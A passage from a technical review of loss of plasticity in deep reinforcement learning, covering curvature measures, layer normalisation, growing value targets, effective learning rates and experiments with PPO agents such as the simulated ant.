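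Resetting the last layer also helped, but a mild penalty on large weights, clearing the optimiser's statistics, and shrinking the weights while adding noise did not. The researchers concluded that the best remedies smooth the loss landscape. In the convolutional network, layer normalisation prevented the rise in sharpness that occurred without it, and the effect was stronger when the outputs were large.

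*XQC* (2025) supports the link in larger agents. It found that, in critic networks, predicting probabilities gave a much better-conditioned loss landscape than using a squared error, meaning that the steepest and flattest directions differed less. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations across a batch of inputs, gave condition numbers orders of magnitude smaller than layer normalisation did.

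### Layer normalisation on 57 Atari games

To test whether the result held on full-sized problems, Lyle and colleagues added layer normalisation after every hidden layer of a Double DQN agent. They trained it on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames, with three seeds per game and no further tuning. Scores improved robustly across the benchmark.

They caution that this evidence doesn't definitively show that reduced plasticity loss caused the gain. They reported scores, gradients and curvature for the Atari agents but no probe results, so there is no direct measure of whether the normalised networks were more plastic.

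In many of the games with large gains, the ordinary agent had badly conditioned curvature or nearly parallel gradients. However, the researchers saw no obvious correlation between the Hessian's eigenvalues and an agent's score, although they computed the eigenvalues for only one seed per game.

The gradients in Freeway were more informative, because agents tend to either learn the game well or fail completely. In every seed that failed, the gradients of different inputs stayed nearly parallel, as they had been at the start, while in every seed that learned they became more independent. The failed agents had not lost an ability they once had, so layer normalisation may also help networks that never start learning properly. Lyle and colleagues could not tell whether parallel gradients cause the plateau or result from it.

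Layer normalisation changes too many things to be a clean test of curvature. According to Klein and colleagues, it also reduces dormant neurons, limits large gradients and counteracts the overestimation of values. Because it rescales a layer's output, doubling the layer's weights doesn't change what the network computes, so an update of the same size has less effect as the weights grow. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) found that Rainbow agents on Atari scored worse when this gradual slowdown in learning was removed. Part of the benefit of layer normalisation may therefore come from an unplanned learning-rate schedule.

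Normalisation also doesn't always preserve plasticity. In *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026), a network with layer normalisation and one with batch normalisation each lost plasticity in all ten runs on a long sequence of image-classification tasks.

### Fewer directions of curvature

Lewandowski and colleagues proposed a more specific curvature explanation, arguing that a network loses plasticity when its loss landscape has fewer curved directions at the start of a new task. They count these directions by applying Kumar and colleagues' effective rank, with its 99% cutoff, to the Hessian.

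The Hessian's effective rank can fall while sharpness grows. If a Hessian has 100 eigenvalues of 1, its effective rank is 100. If one of them grows to 10,000, that direction accounts for 99.02% of the total and the effective rank falls to 1, although the other 99 directions are as curved as before.

The evidence comes from supervised learning. In a small test with shuffled MNIST labels, networks with ReLU and leaky ReLU lost plasticity, while those with tanh or no activation function did not. Each earlier explanation failed to account for the results in at least one of these networks. For instance, the updates in the leaky ReLU network kept getting larger even though it lost plasticity, and the feature rank of the tanh network fell without any loss of plasticity. Across four larger benchmarks, the effective rank of the Hessian tended to fall when plasticity did.

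The full Hessian was too large to compute, so Lewandowski and colleagues estimated its rank from the gradients of individual examples. The estimate therefore depends on how similar those gradients are, much like the interference measure of Lyle and colleagues. The estimate became less accurate in later tasks, when plasticity was worst. Lewandowski and colleagues also say it is unclear what makes networks lose curvature.

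Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, give a condition for when such a loss prevents learning. They study a simplified network in which each ReLU stays permanently on or off for a given input. The error then splits into independent parts, and K steps of training multiply each part by (1 − ηλ)ᴷ, where λ is an eigenvalue of the network's tangent kernel. To shrink a part to a fraction γ of its initial size, the eigenvalue has to be at least

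$$\epsilon = \frac{1-\gamma^{1/K}}{\eta} \approx \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\eta K}$$

With 2,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.001 and a target of 1%, this threshold is about 2.3. The network can learn a new task only if the initial error is small or lies almost entirely in directions whose eigenvalues exceed the threshold. Growth in one eigenvalue can lower the effective rank, but it lowers the number of eigenvalues above the threshold only if the learning rate also has to be reduced.

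Prakash and colleagues trained an image network on a long sequence of tasks and found many curved directions at the start of task 50 but only a few isolated ones by task 300. This collapse came before the network failed to learn. Together, a penalty on large weights and a reward for high feature rank preserved curvature and plasticity in three supervised benchmarks and one reinforcement learning task, in which a simulated ant walks on ground with changing friction.

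This is better evidence than a correlation, but the weight penalty also changes the network in ways unrelated to curvature. Used alone, the penalty preserved plasticity in most of the tests, while the reward for feature rank failed in all four. The researchers acknowledge that their causal claim is empirical. They leave to future work the theory for reinforcement learning, where policies and values also change.

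### The same test applied to curvature

*A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* (Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt, 2025) also reports counterexamples to the curvature measures, found by comparing pairs of networks on 40 rounds of memorising random labels. In one pair, both networks kept a similarly high Hessian rank, but the accuracy of one fell to about 10% while the other stayed at about 65%. In another pair, sharpness rose in both networks but only one collapsed. Like weight size, curvature therefore can't be the single cause in every case, but it could still be one cause among several.

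Baveja and colleagues did better by combining two signals, the noise in the gradients and how much the sharpness varied from step to step. They used these to set a maximum step size for each layer, and keeping steps below it preserved accuracy. Whether a given curvature does damage may thus depend on the step size, which would explain why curvature alone is a poor predictor.

Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) tested how well each quantity predicts later learning in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. They saved networks throughout long sequences of tasks, then checked whether each quantity predicted which network in a pair would reduce its error by a larger fraction over the next 100 steps. Random guessing would be right half the time.

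| Measure | Slowly changing regression | Digits with scrambled pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Feature rank (entropy-based) | 70% | 87% |
| Hessian rank | 75% | 72% |
| Share of active neurons | 68% | 39% |
| Gradient strength and reliability | 98% | 90% |

Hessian rank did better than feature rank on one task and worse on the other. The share of active neurons did worse than chance on the second task, where networks with more active neurons usually learned less.

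The best measure multiplies the squared size of the gradient, relative to the current error, by the share of the gradient that is signal rather than noise. Because it is computed on the new task, it comes close to measuring the first step of learning. It is therefore a good warning sign of plasticity loss, but it doesn't explain how the network lost its plasticity.

Wang and colleagues also proved that a network can have a high feature rank and still be unable to learn. In their example, the output weights are zero and the features cover all but two of the possible directions. With 100 inputs, the feature rank is 98 out of a possible 100. If the new targets lie entirely in the two missing directions, the gradient is zero and training makes no progress. A randomly initialised network that is wide enough can fit the same targets almost perfectly in a single step.

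## Growing value targets and growing weights

In the image-classification game that Lyle and colleagues used in 2023, the value of the correct action climbed towards 100 while the values of the other nine actions stayed one point lower. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues returned to that game in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) and concluded that the growing size of the targets caused the agent's trouble, and that moving targets alone would not have done the same damage.

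### Values that rise together

Values in an Atari game can rise in the same way. Suppose an agent with a discount of 0.99 scores a point every 100 steps. Its values then range from about 0.6 just after a point to 1.6 just before the next one. If it improves to a point every ten steps, they range from about 9.6 to 10.5. The average has grown tenfold, but the spread is still about 1. Most of what the network must output is now a shared offset, which doesn't help it choose an action.

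Squared error gives this offset a lot of weight. The table shows a network that outputs zero for all ten actions in the image game at the start and the end of the climb.

| | Targets of 1 and 0 | Targets of 100 and 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.1 | 9,820.9 |
| Part due to the average target | 0.01 | 9,820.81 |
| Part due to differences between actions | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Gradient on the correct action's output | −2 | −200 |

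In this game, a DQN agent's targets rise by at most 1 each time the target network refreshes, so the agent never faces the whole jump at once. But larger targets also make small relative errors produce larger losses and gradients. A 1% error on a target of 100 gives a squared error of 1 and a gradient of 2, as much as confusing a right action with a wrong one. On a target of 1, it gives 0.0001 and 0.02.

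Lyle and colleagues tested the effect of large targets separately from that of moving targets by training a convolutional network without an agent. They trained it on 10,000 images with fixed targets, which they made by adding an offset of 0, 8, 16 or 32 to the sine function from their earlier probe tasks. They then trained it on new random targets, with either the same offset or none. In both cases, networks that had started with larger offsets fitted the new targets worse.

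In another test, scaling up targets whose average was zero did not cause the same damage, so a large average seems to matter more than large values in general. The baseline in these tests was a network trained on targets without an offset, rather than a newly initialized network, so the results measure the harm added by the offset but not the total loss of plasticity.

### How the offset ends up in the weights

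The last layer of the network computes

$$Q(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + b$$

where φ(x) are the features and b is a bias, a constant that the layer adds for every input. The easiest way to represent an offset of 100 would be to set b to 100. The trained networks did not do this, and the size of their biases showed no consistent trend as the offset grew. Instead, their features gained a component that was almost the same for every image, and the output weights turned it into the offset.

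The optimiser probably explains why the weights grow. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, the bias moves by about 0.001 per step and would need 100,000 steps to reach 100. If 200 hidden units each output about 1, moving all their output weights by 0.001 raises the prediction by 0.2, so the prediction reaches 100 in 500 steps. It takes even fewer steps in practice because the features grow at the same time.

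The shared component then dominates the features. Without layer normalisation, the largest singular value of the feature matrix rose from around 10³ for targets averaging zero to around 10⁸ for targets averaging 100. The curvature of the output layer's error grows with the square of the singular values, so a direction 100 times as strong as another has 10,000 times the curvature. A learning rate small enough for stable training in the stronger direction is far too small for the weaker one.

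The largest singular value stayed high even after the networks had learned new targets without an offset. Layer normalisation reduced the damage by limiting the size of the features. But the other directions still became weak relative to the largest one, and the networks fitted new targets less well.

### Classification instead of regression

In the image game, a discount of 0.99 made even an agent with layer normalisation lose plasticity. Replacing the squared error with the binned classification loss from the 2023 experiments appeared to solve the problem completely. With that loss, the network can represent a value of 99 as one of its bins, without large features.

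The same loss failed at a discount of 0, where the only targets are 0 and 1. The network put so much probability on particular bins that new targets caused a spike in the loss. Mixing a little uniform probability into every target fixed this.

In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) tested classification losses on a larger scale. Their best method, HL-Gauss, spreads each target over about six neighbouring bins in a bell curve. On 60 Atari games with 200 million frames each, DQN scored substantially higher with HL-Gauss than with squared error. When part of the network was a mixture of experts, the gain in IQM was about 30% on 20 games. The same output format with squared error did not help, so the benefit depends on the loss.

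Two of their experiments connect these gains to plasticity. In the first, they trained networks on images while the offset of the targets rose from 0 to 32 in steps of 8, and the classification losses preserved plasticity better than squared error. In the second, they compared Q-learning with SARSA on a fixed Atari dataset. SARSA builds its targets from the next action in the dataset, so it estimates the value of a fixed policy. Most of the advantage of HL-Gauss disappeared with SARSA.

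Farebrother and colleagues take this as evidence that classification helps with non-stationarity. However, SARSA still bootstraps, so its targets climb from near zero to the policy's true value. If this rise were the main problem, HL-Gauss should have kept more of its advantage under SARSA. SARSA does not take the highest of several noisy estimates, so classification may help partly by limiting overestimated values.

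The standard Atari setup repeats the agent's previous action 25% of the time, which adds randomness. In their experiments without this rule, HL-Gauss and squared error performed about the same, even though an improving agent's values would still rise. The gain on Atari therefore seems to come largely from handling noisy targets rather than growing ones.

The simpler version, which puts all the probability on the two nearest bins, preserved plasticity in the image game but did worse than squared error on the 60 games. Rainbow also uses a classification loss, and it still lost plasticity when Abbas and colleagues switched it between games. Classification probably protects networks from large offsets, but its success on Atari is weak evidence that offsets cause the plateaus there.

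### Dead and linear neurons

Besides large targets, Lyle and colleagues studied changes in a neuron's preactivation as a cause of plasticity loss. The preactivation is the weighted sum z that the neuron computes before applying its activation function. Suppose that a ReLU's preactivation ranges from −2 to 2 over the training images, so only some images switch it on. If training lowers every value by 3, the range becomes −5 to −1 and the neuron is dead. If it raises every value by 3, the range becomes 1 to 5 and the neuron passes on z unchanged for every image.

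They call a neuron of the second kind linearised, or a "zombie" unit. Like the always-firing neurons that Robine and colleagues studied, it is not included in a count of dormant neurons. A network made only of such units is a linear function of its inputs, however many layers it has, so the rank of its tangent kernel is at most the rank of its inputs. With images of 784 pixels, an update can change the outputs in at most 784 independent ways, even if there are 10,000 images to fit.

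To see how neurons reach this state, the researchers trained a small network to memorise random labels for handwritten digits, and then reshuffled the labels. Many neurons died soon after the change, in four steps:

1. The network is confident in answers that are now wrong, so the loss pushes it to become less certain.
2. It could do this by shrinking its output weights, but it mostly shrinks its features.
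3. A ReLU's output is never negative, so shrinking it means lowering the preactivation. For many neurons, the gradient does this for all images at once.
4. Adam's running average of squared gradients is out of date, so the steps are too long, and within a few steps the neuron's whole range can fall below zero.

Later, the gradients for different images became more varied, and some neurons recovered. Clearing Adam's statistics when the labels changed roughly halved the number of dead neurons, so oversized steps explain only part of the problem.

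These networks were classifiers. A DQN agent trained with squared error has no confident label predictions to unlearn, but something similar could happen if its targets dropped suddenly, for instance after a switch to a game where points are rare.

The damage also depends on how sudden the change is. The researchers reshuffled between 1% and 100% of the labels at a time, keeping the total amount of reshuffling the same. Changing 1% at a time did little harm, but changing 10% made the networks decline much faster. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* adds that blending one task into the next can reduce loss of plasticity even when the tasks change abruptly. In ordinary training on one Atari game, the replay buffer and the target network already smooth many of the changes, so this mechanism should matter most when the game itself changes.

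The evidence that linearised neurons do harm is mostly correlational. In an 18-layer image network, their number rose and fell with the error on later tasks, even with activation functions that cannot produce dead neurons.

In a more direct test, the researchers replaced all of a small network's initial weights with their absolute values, which made every neuron in the second layer linear. The network made no progress in 2,000 steps. But positive weights also make the neurons respond in similar ways, so linearity may not be the only reason. In another test, shifting the activation function away from the centre of the normalised preactivations did not always hurt, and the researchers suspect that keeping the range stable matters more than its exact position.

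### Separating the causes and combining the remedies

Weight growth is the remaining mechanism. Lyle and colleagues trained several kinds of network for 15 million steps on CIFAR-10 images with random labels that changed repeatedly. In all of them, the weights grew as plasticity declined. In networks with normalisation layers, performance fell smoothly as the weights grew. In the others, the weights grew quickly and then stopped, because so many neurons had died that few gradients were left to change the weights.

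A network with smaller weights can therefore be in worse condition than one with larger weights. This may be why weight size did not consistently predict plasticity among the 128 small agents, even though large weights can do harm.

The researchers call two mechanisms independent if, on some learning problem, completely fixing one still leaves a loss of plasticity from the other. As evidence of independence, they give cases where a single remedy was not enough.

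| Learning problem | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photos from a series of locations | Penalty on large weights | Performance declined, but not when layer normalisation was added |
| Random image labels, long training | Layer normalisation | Plasticity declined, but not when the weight penalty was added |
| Fixed targets with a large offset | Layer normalisation | New targets were still harder to fit |

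These cases make it unlikely that a single mechanism explains every loss of plasticity, but they don't show how often each mechanism matters. Layer normalisation changes more than the preactivations, so the first case does not prove that preactivations were responsible.

Weight growth is also one step in the mechanism that Klein and colleagues proposed for large targets, but the weight penalty alone was not enough for agents with such targets. The offset also distorts the features directly, so preventing weight growth does not remove all of the offset's effects.

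With a combination of layer normalisation and a weight penalty, three kinds of network tended to become more accurate from task to task over 20 image tasks of 75,000 steps each. The images, the labels or both changed between tasks. Adding other remedies, including InFeR and an optimiser that takes curvature into account, gave no consistent further gain.

In a longer, 500,000-step version of the image game, agents with no remedies soon did no better than guessing on the probe tasks. Combining layer normalisation, the weight penalty and the classification loss gave much better results, and some networks ended up better at the probes than they were at the start.

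The results on 57 Atari games were less impressive. Adding layer normalisation to Rainbow and to C51, a DQN variant that predicts probabilities for 51 possible values, improved scores modestly, but the weight penalty interfered with learning. In Seaquest, the agent's weights were several orders of magnitude smaller than those that had caused trouble on the image tasks, so weight growth alone was probably not a problem, at least in that game.

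### The effective learning rate

Weight growth has a different effect in networks with layer normalisation, because multiplying the weights before a normalisation layer by a positive number c does not change the output. If L is the loss as a function of these weights θ, then L(cθ) = L(θ). Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives

$$c\,\nabla L(c\theta) = \nabla L(\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nabla L(c\theta) = \tfrac{1}{c}\nabla L(\theta)$$

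A step of gradient descent from cθ with learning rate η is then

$$c\theta - \eta\,\nabla L(c\theta) = c\left(\theta - \frac{\eta}{c^2}\,\nabla L(\theta)\right)$$

The factor c outside the brackets has no effect on the output. The step therefore changes the network exactly as a step from θ with the learning rate η/c² would. If θ has length 1, then c is the size (norm) of the actual weights, and the effective learning rate is

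$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\|\text{weights}\|^2}$$

One factor of c comes from the smaller gradient, and the other comes from the longer weight vector, which needs a longer step to turn by the same angle. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradient has length 2 when the weights have norm 1. The step has length 0.2 and turns the weights by about 11 degrees. If the weights grow to norm 10, the gradient shrinks to 0.2 and the step to 0.02, which turns the weights by about 0.11 degrees, so learning is about 100 times slower.

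Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so smaller gradients largely don't shorten the steps. A step of length 0.2 stays about that long and turns the larger weights by about 1.1 degrees, so learning is only ten times slower. The effective learning rate is then η divided by the norm of the weights. If the gradients become smaller than Adam's constant ε, the steps shrink with them, and the effective learning rate moves back towards η divided by the squared norm.

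*Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) mentions an earlier, simpler version of this idea, that large weights are hard to change with Adam because the learning rate limits its step size.

The weights also tend to grow even though rescaling them does not change the loss. The gradient is therefore always perpendicular to them, so each gradient step makes them a little longer. Starting from norm 1, a million steps of length 0.01 raise the squared norm by 100, so the final norm is about 10.

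### Holding the weights at a constant size

*Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* tests whether this slowdown causes the loss of plasticity. Its method, Normalize-and-Project (NaP), puts layer normalisation before every activation function and regularly rescales each layer's weights to their initial norm.

An ordinary network with layer normalisation got worse as its weights grew during training on CIFAR-10 images with 500 successive sets of random labels. Scaling the weights back after each set kept it as good as a fresh network. This is strong evidence that weight growth caused the decline, because the rescaling leaves the network's outputs unchanged and affects only how fast it learns afterwards.

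Layer normalisation can also help dead neurons recover. It divides a layer's preactivations by their overall size, so a change in a dead neuron's input has a small effect on its neighbours' outputs. The dead neuron therefore gets a small gradient, which Adam can scale up into a useful update.

On single Atari games, however, the slowdown in learning caused by weight growth often helps Rainbow. The researchers therefore replaced it with a schedule that lowered the learning rate from 0.0000625 to 0.000001, roughly matching the average slowdown from weight growth. Across 57 games and four seeds, NaP with this schedule beat plain Rainbow, Rainbow with layer normalisation and NaP with a constant rate.

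The timing of the learning rate schedule affected where scores levelled off. In tests on a third of the games, when the learning rate decreased quickly, scores rose fast early on and then often plateaued. When the decrease was spread over the whole run, scores improved slowly and then rose late. A decrease that ended halfway through the run worked best. In several games, the score jumped near the end of the schedule. Some plateaus may therefore occur because the learning rate is still too high for the agent to refine its values, which is nearly the opposite of a network that has become too slow to learn.

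This may also explain why penalising large weights did not help the Double DQN agents in the plasticity injection experiments, a result that puzzled Nikishin and colleagues. The penalty keeps the effective learning rate high. However, those agents did not use layer normalisation, so the formula applies to them only loosely.

The slowdown becomes harmful when the game changes. Agents played the ten-game sequence from Abbas and colleagues twice, with 20 million frames per game. On the second pass, NaP learned about as well as a fresh network, while Rainbow did much worse with or without layer normalisation. Every agent restarted its optimiser and learning-rate schedule at each switch. These conditions were somewhat idealised, because an agent would normally have to notice the change by itself.

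### Raising the learning rate again

If a low effective learning rate keeps a network from changing, raising it should help the network learn again. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, mostly by measuring how well networks generalise. Grokking is a sudden improvement on unseen examples long after a network has memorised its training data. The researchers expected that whatever lets a network replace memorised features would also let it replace outdated ones.

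They trained a small transformer on addition modulo 117, using 20% of the possible pairs. Even after several hundred thousand steps at a low learning rate, raising the rate to 0.01 made the network generalise, but raising it to 0.001 did not. They then trained image classifiers on 10% or 50% of a dataset before adding the rest, much as Berariu and colleagues had. Raising the learning rate when the new data arrived closed the accuracy gap this usually leaves, as long as the weights had not grown in the meantime.

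On Atari at the standard replay ratio, Rainbow agents with NaP did better with a learning rate that repeatedly rose and fell than with periodic resets or a constant rate. But a single gradual decrease worked about as well, so raising the rate again added little. The benefit seems to come from spending enough time at the right learning rates.

The researchers tested DQN on 20 games at a replay ratio of 1, four times the standard. Cycling the learning rate beat both a constant high rate and a constant low rate in several games but was unstable in others, such as Seaquest. Stopping after ten cycles, at 40 million frames, and continuing at a low rate gave large and consistent gains. This fits the idea that heavy early training leaves features that the agent needs to replace. But the researchers did not measure the agents' plasticity, and they did not hold the size of the DQN agents' weights constant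 in the first of these tests, so the gains could also come from a better learning-rate schedule.

### What a prediction of progress can miss

The relation between gradients, step size and progress is also the subject of the 2026 theory by Wang and colleagues. Optimisation readiness (OR), the measure that predicted later learning best in their tests, has the formula

$$\text{OR} = \frac{\|g\|^2}{L} \cdot R, \qquad R = \frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2 + V}$$

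Here L is the current loss, g is its gradient over all the data, and V is the variance of the gradient between small batches. They prove that one step of gradient descent reduces the loss by an expected fraction of at least

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{\beta}\,\text{OR}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\eta\beta}{R}$$

The proof requires that the batch gradients are correct on average, that the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance in the weights, and that the learning rate η is below R/β. For example, if ‖g‖² = 4, L = 2, V = 12 and β = 10, then R = 0.25, OR = 0.5, and the learning rate must be below 0.025. At half that limit, the guaranteed reduction is 0.25 / 10 × 0.5 = 0.0125, or 1.25% of the loss.

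Wang and colleagues also tested the measure on a new type of image. They trained networks on handwritten digits with scrambled pixels, then tested them on scrambled pictures of clothing. The measure ranked pairs of networks correctly 97% of the time, compared with 89% for feature rank.

The theory covers only a single step of plain gradient descent, not Adam. Its smoothness assumption also fails for networks whose output doesn't depend on the scale of their weights, because their gradients grow without limit as the weights approach zero. The measure should still detect weight growth in such networks, since making the weights 10 times larger makes ‖g‖² 100 times smaller.

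Large value targets are a harder case. Wang and colleagues measure progress as the fraction by which the loss falls, and they tested only supervised tasks. By this measure, the network in the image game that learns to output 99.1 for every action removes more than 99.99% of its initial error, but it still chooses actions at random.

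## Agents that learn only from fresh data

Most of the evidence so far comes from agents with a replay buffer, so old data could be part of the problem. One way to check is to test agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which discards its data almost immediately. If PPO agents also lose plasticity, a long-lived buffer is not necessary for the loss.

A PPO agent learns a policy, which chooses actions, and a value function, which predicts future reward. It plays for a short time, makes a few passes over the new experience and throws it away. The agents of Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collect 1,024 transitions and go through them three times in batches of 64. After 48 updates, the data is gone. The policy's training maximises

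$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(r\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

where Â is the estimated advantage of the action that the agent took. Suppose the agent took a good action with probability 0.5, and ε is 0.2. Raising the probability above 0.6 brings no further gain until the agent has collected new data.

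Training remains non-stationary even when an agent discards old data, because the inputs and targets still change as the agent learns, as Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

### Ten rounds of mazes

Juliani and Ash trained PPO agents in small mazes, where the agent has 100 steps to collect blue jewels and avoid red ones. Training lasted ten rounds with 100 mazes in each, and the researchers changed something between rounds:

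| Change | What happens at the start of a round |
|---|---|
| Permute | The parts of the input swap places, in the same way for every maze |
| Window | 100 new mazes replace the old ones |
| Expand | 100 new mazes join the old ones |

They compared an agent that kept its network with one that got new weights every round, with five runs each. Under the permute and window changes, the agent that kept its network did clearly worse on both its training mazes and unseen ones. Under the expand change, it did somewhat better than the other agent on the training mazes but worse on unseen ones. They found similar results in CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels.

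The window result is the most surprising because the new mazes come from the same distribution as the old ones, so earlier practice should help. However, the experiment measured scores rather than the ability to fit a probe task, and resets also change exploration, which could explain part of the gap.

Weight size and the number of dead units both correlated with the change in score. When Juliani and Ash put all their measurements into one regression, weight size and gradient size still predicted training scores, but the number of dead units did not. For scores on unseen mazes, only the number of dead units remained predictive. They suggest that plasticity declines as the weights move away from their initial distribution.

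This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the data points are agents trained with different remedies, several of which pull weights towards zero or towards their starting values. The correlation therefore partly reflects the fact that these remedies helped. It also differs from the result of Lyle and colleagues, who found in 128 small DQN agents that the relation between weight size and plasticity changed sign with the type of image.

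Resetting the output layers did not solve the problem under any of the three changes, and plasticity injection did worse than no remedy. This version of injection renewed only the output layers, whereas Nikishin and colleagues had renewed the last two layers. The result therefore suggests that the damage in these PPO agents was in the earlier layers, but not that it was of a different kind from DQN's. CReLU, which had rescued Rainbow when it switched between games, helped with new mazes but not with permuted inputs.

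Juliani and Ash also tested Montezuma's Revenge, using PPO with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Over 20 runs, agents scored higher when a remedy kept their weights near the initial distribution. One of these remedies multiplied the weights by 1 − 10⁻⁸ at each update and added equally small noise. A million updates would shrink the weights by only about 1%, so it is a little hard to see how this could restore much plasticity.

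### Damage that shows only on unseen data

In the mazes, layer normalisation fixed the decline in training scores but not always the decline in scores on unseen mazes. Igl and colleagues had already found a case where only generalisation got worse.

In one experiment, an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 images for 2,500 passes through the data. For the first 1,000 passes, the training data either started as a small part of the dataset and gradually grew to include the rest, or started with wrong labels that were gradually corrected. The last 1,500 passes used the full, correct dataset. Final training accuracy was almost the same as for a network trained on the full, correct dataset throughout, but test accuracy was considerably lower and had stopped improving.

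Their explanation is that a network tends to reuse old features, which they call "legacy features", if they are good enough for the new data, even when better ones exist. To test the idea, they trained networks on partly corrupted data for 700 passes and on clean data for another 800. They measured how useful the early features were by freezing them and training only a new output layer on the clean data.

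Early features that gave a test accuracy of about 30% did little lasting harm, but those that gave about 60% markedly lowered final accuracy. The network seems to have replaced the useless features and kept the mediocre ones.

This result is evidence against dead neurons as the main cause, since the networks with the worst early training recovered well. Low feature rank does not seem to explain the result either, because the networks that generalised poorly relied on more feature directions than those that generalised well. Igl and colleagues therefore seem to have found a separate problem from the collapse in trainability that most of the Atari work describes.

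A PPO agent has no buffer of past data from which to relearn after a reset. "Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning" introduces ITER, which instead repeatedly trains a fresh network to imitate the current one and then replaces the current one with it. The method was tested on six ProcGen games, with five runs per game. Agents trained on 500 levels and were tested on others. ITER raised the average test score, even though all the agents already had a penalty on large weights. In Climber, it improved the test score without improving the training score, as expected if changing training data can harm generalization without harming training performance.

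Training a new network to imitate an old one of the same design can improve test accuracy even when the data never change, and this could explain the gains in the games. Igl and colleagues acknowledge this effect. Their image experiment controls for it better, because the new network was trained only on the old network's top answer for each image, not its full set of probabilities. The new network still recovered the accuracy of a network trained on clean data throughout.

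### An ant on changing ground

The best-known PPO result comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which trained a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints to move forward quickly without wasting effort. Every 2 million steps, the friction between its feet and the floor changed to a new value drawn from 0.02 to 2.00 on a logarithmic scale, so the ant had to relearn how to walk. The policy and value function had separate networks, each with two hidden layers of 256 units.

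Across 100 runs, standard PPO did well until the first change in friction and then got steadily worse. Lyle and colleagues had proposed making Adam average gradients and squared gradients over the same period. This helped at first, but the agent still declined after the first two changes.

The researchers then kept the friction constant for 50 million steps. The average score over 30 runs rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant, its feature rank had dropped and its weights had kept growing. Experiments on this kind of task usually stop at about 3 million steps, too early to show the collapse.

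Dohare and colleagues point out that a falling score means the agent forgot a good policy, while its failure to recover is the sign of lost plasticity. Even that sign is ambiguous, because a simulated ant that keeps falling collects little useful data, and a healthy network might not learn to walk from it either. Nikishin and colleagues had tested whether the data was the problem for SAC by giving a failed agent's data to a new agent, but PPO keeps no replay buffer that could be reused this way.

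### Continual backpropagation and weight penalties

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few little-used units throughout training. It scores each unit by its output h and its outgoing weights w, with a running average:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

A unit with an output of 0.1 and outgoing weights that sum to 20 contributes 2.0, while one with an output of 1.0 and outgoing weights that sum to 0.5 contributes 0.5. ReDo uses only activations, so it would be more likely to recycle the first unit, whereas continual backpropagation would replace the second. Like ReDo, continual backpropagation gives the new unit random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights.

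In the ant experiments, the algorithm replaced one in 10,000 eligible units per update and protected each new unit for 10,000 updates. With these settings, about half the units in a layer would be protected at any time, so the algorithm would replace one unit in a 256-unit layer about every 78 updates.

The ant agents with continual backpropagation showed little or no loss of plasticity when the friction changed, and they kept improving when it was constant. These agents also had a small L2 penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero, because without it the results depended heavily on the settings. The penalty alone also largely preserved performance, but only when it was ten times as strong. Dohare and colleagues argue that the stronger penalty kept the agent stuck with a mediocre policy. On a simulated two-legged walker, the penalty alone did not fully prevent the decline.

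An earlier preprint from the same group, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reported that PPO with continual backpropagation still lost some plasticity on the ant task. In the 2024 experiments, ReDo combined with the penalty did worse than the penalty alone. Dohare and colleagues call this comparison preliminary, but it suggests that replacing inactive units does not fully explain the recovery.

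Karasahin, Wu and Kocer (2025), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar collapse when training a simulated quadrotor to hover in wind that changed every 2 million steps. Averaged over five runs, standard PPO's score collapsed after 10 million steps, and an L2 penalty prevented this. They attribute the collapse to dormant units, though their network used tanh units, which can saturate but cannot die as ReLUs do. This kind of failure therefore does not require dead ReLUs.

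Dohare and colleagues expect plasticity loss to matter most for agents with little or no replay, since a large buffer can hide the effect of new data. Klein and colleagues instead consider replay-based agents more sensitive. Varying the buffer size in a single algorithm would be more informative than running PPO and DQN on the same sequence of tasks, which would not settle the question because the two algorithms differ in much more than the buffer.

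### How widely the policy spreads its actions

Grieco and colleagues proposed that much of the ant's decline comes from σ, a learned number outside the network's layers. For tasks with continuous actions, PPO usually draws each action from a bell curve. The network outputs the mean μ, and σ sets the spread. As the agent becomes more confident, σ tends to shrink.

This has a large effect on training. For a single action a, the gradient and curvature of the log-probability with respect to μ are

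$$\frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial \mu} = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 \log \pi}{\partial \mu^2} = -\frac{1}{\sigma^2}$$

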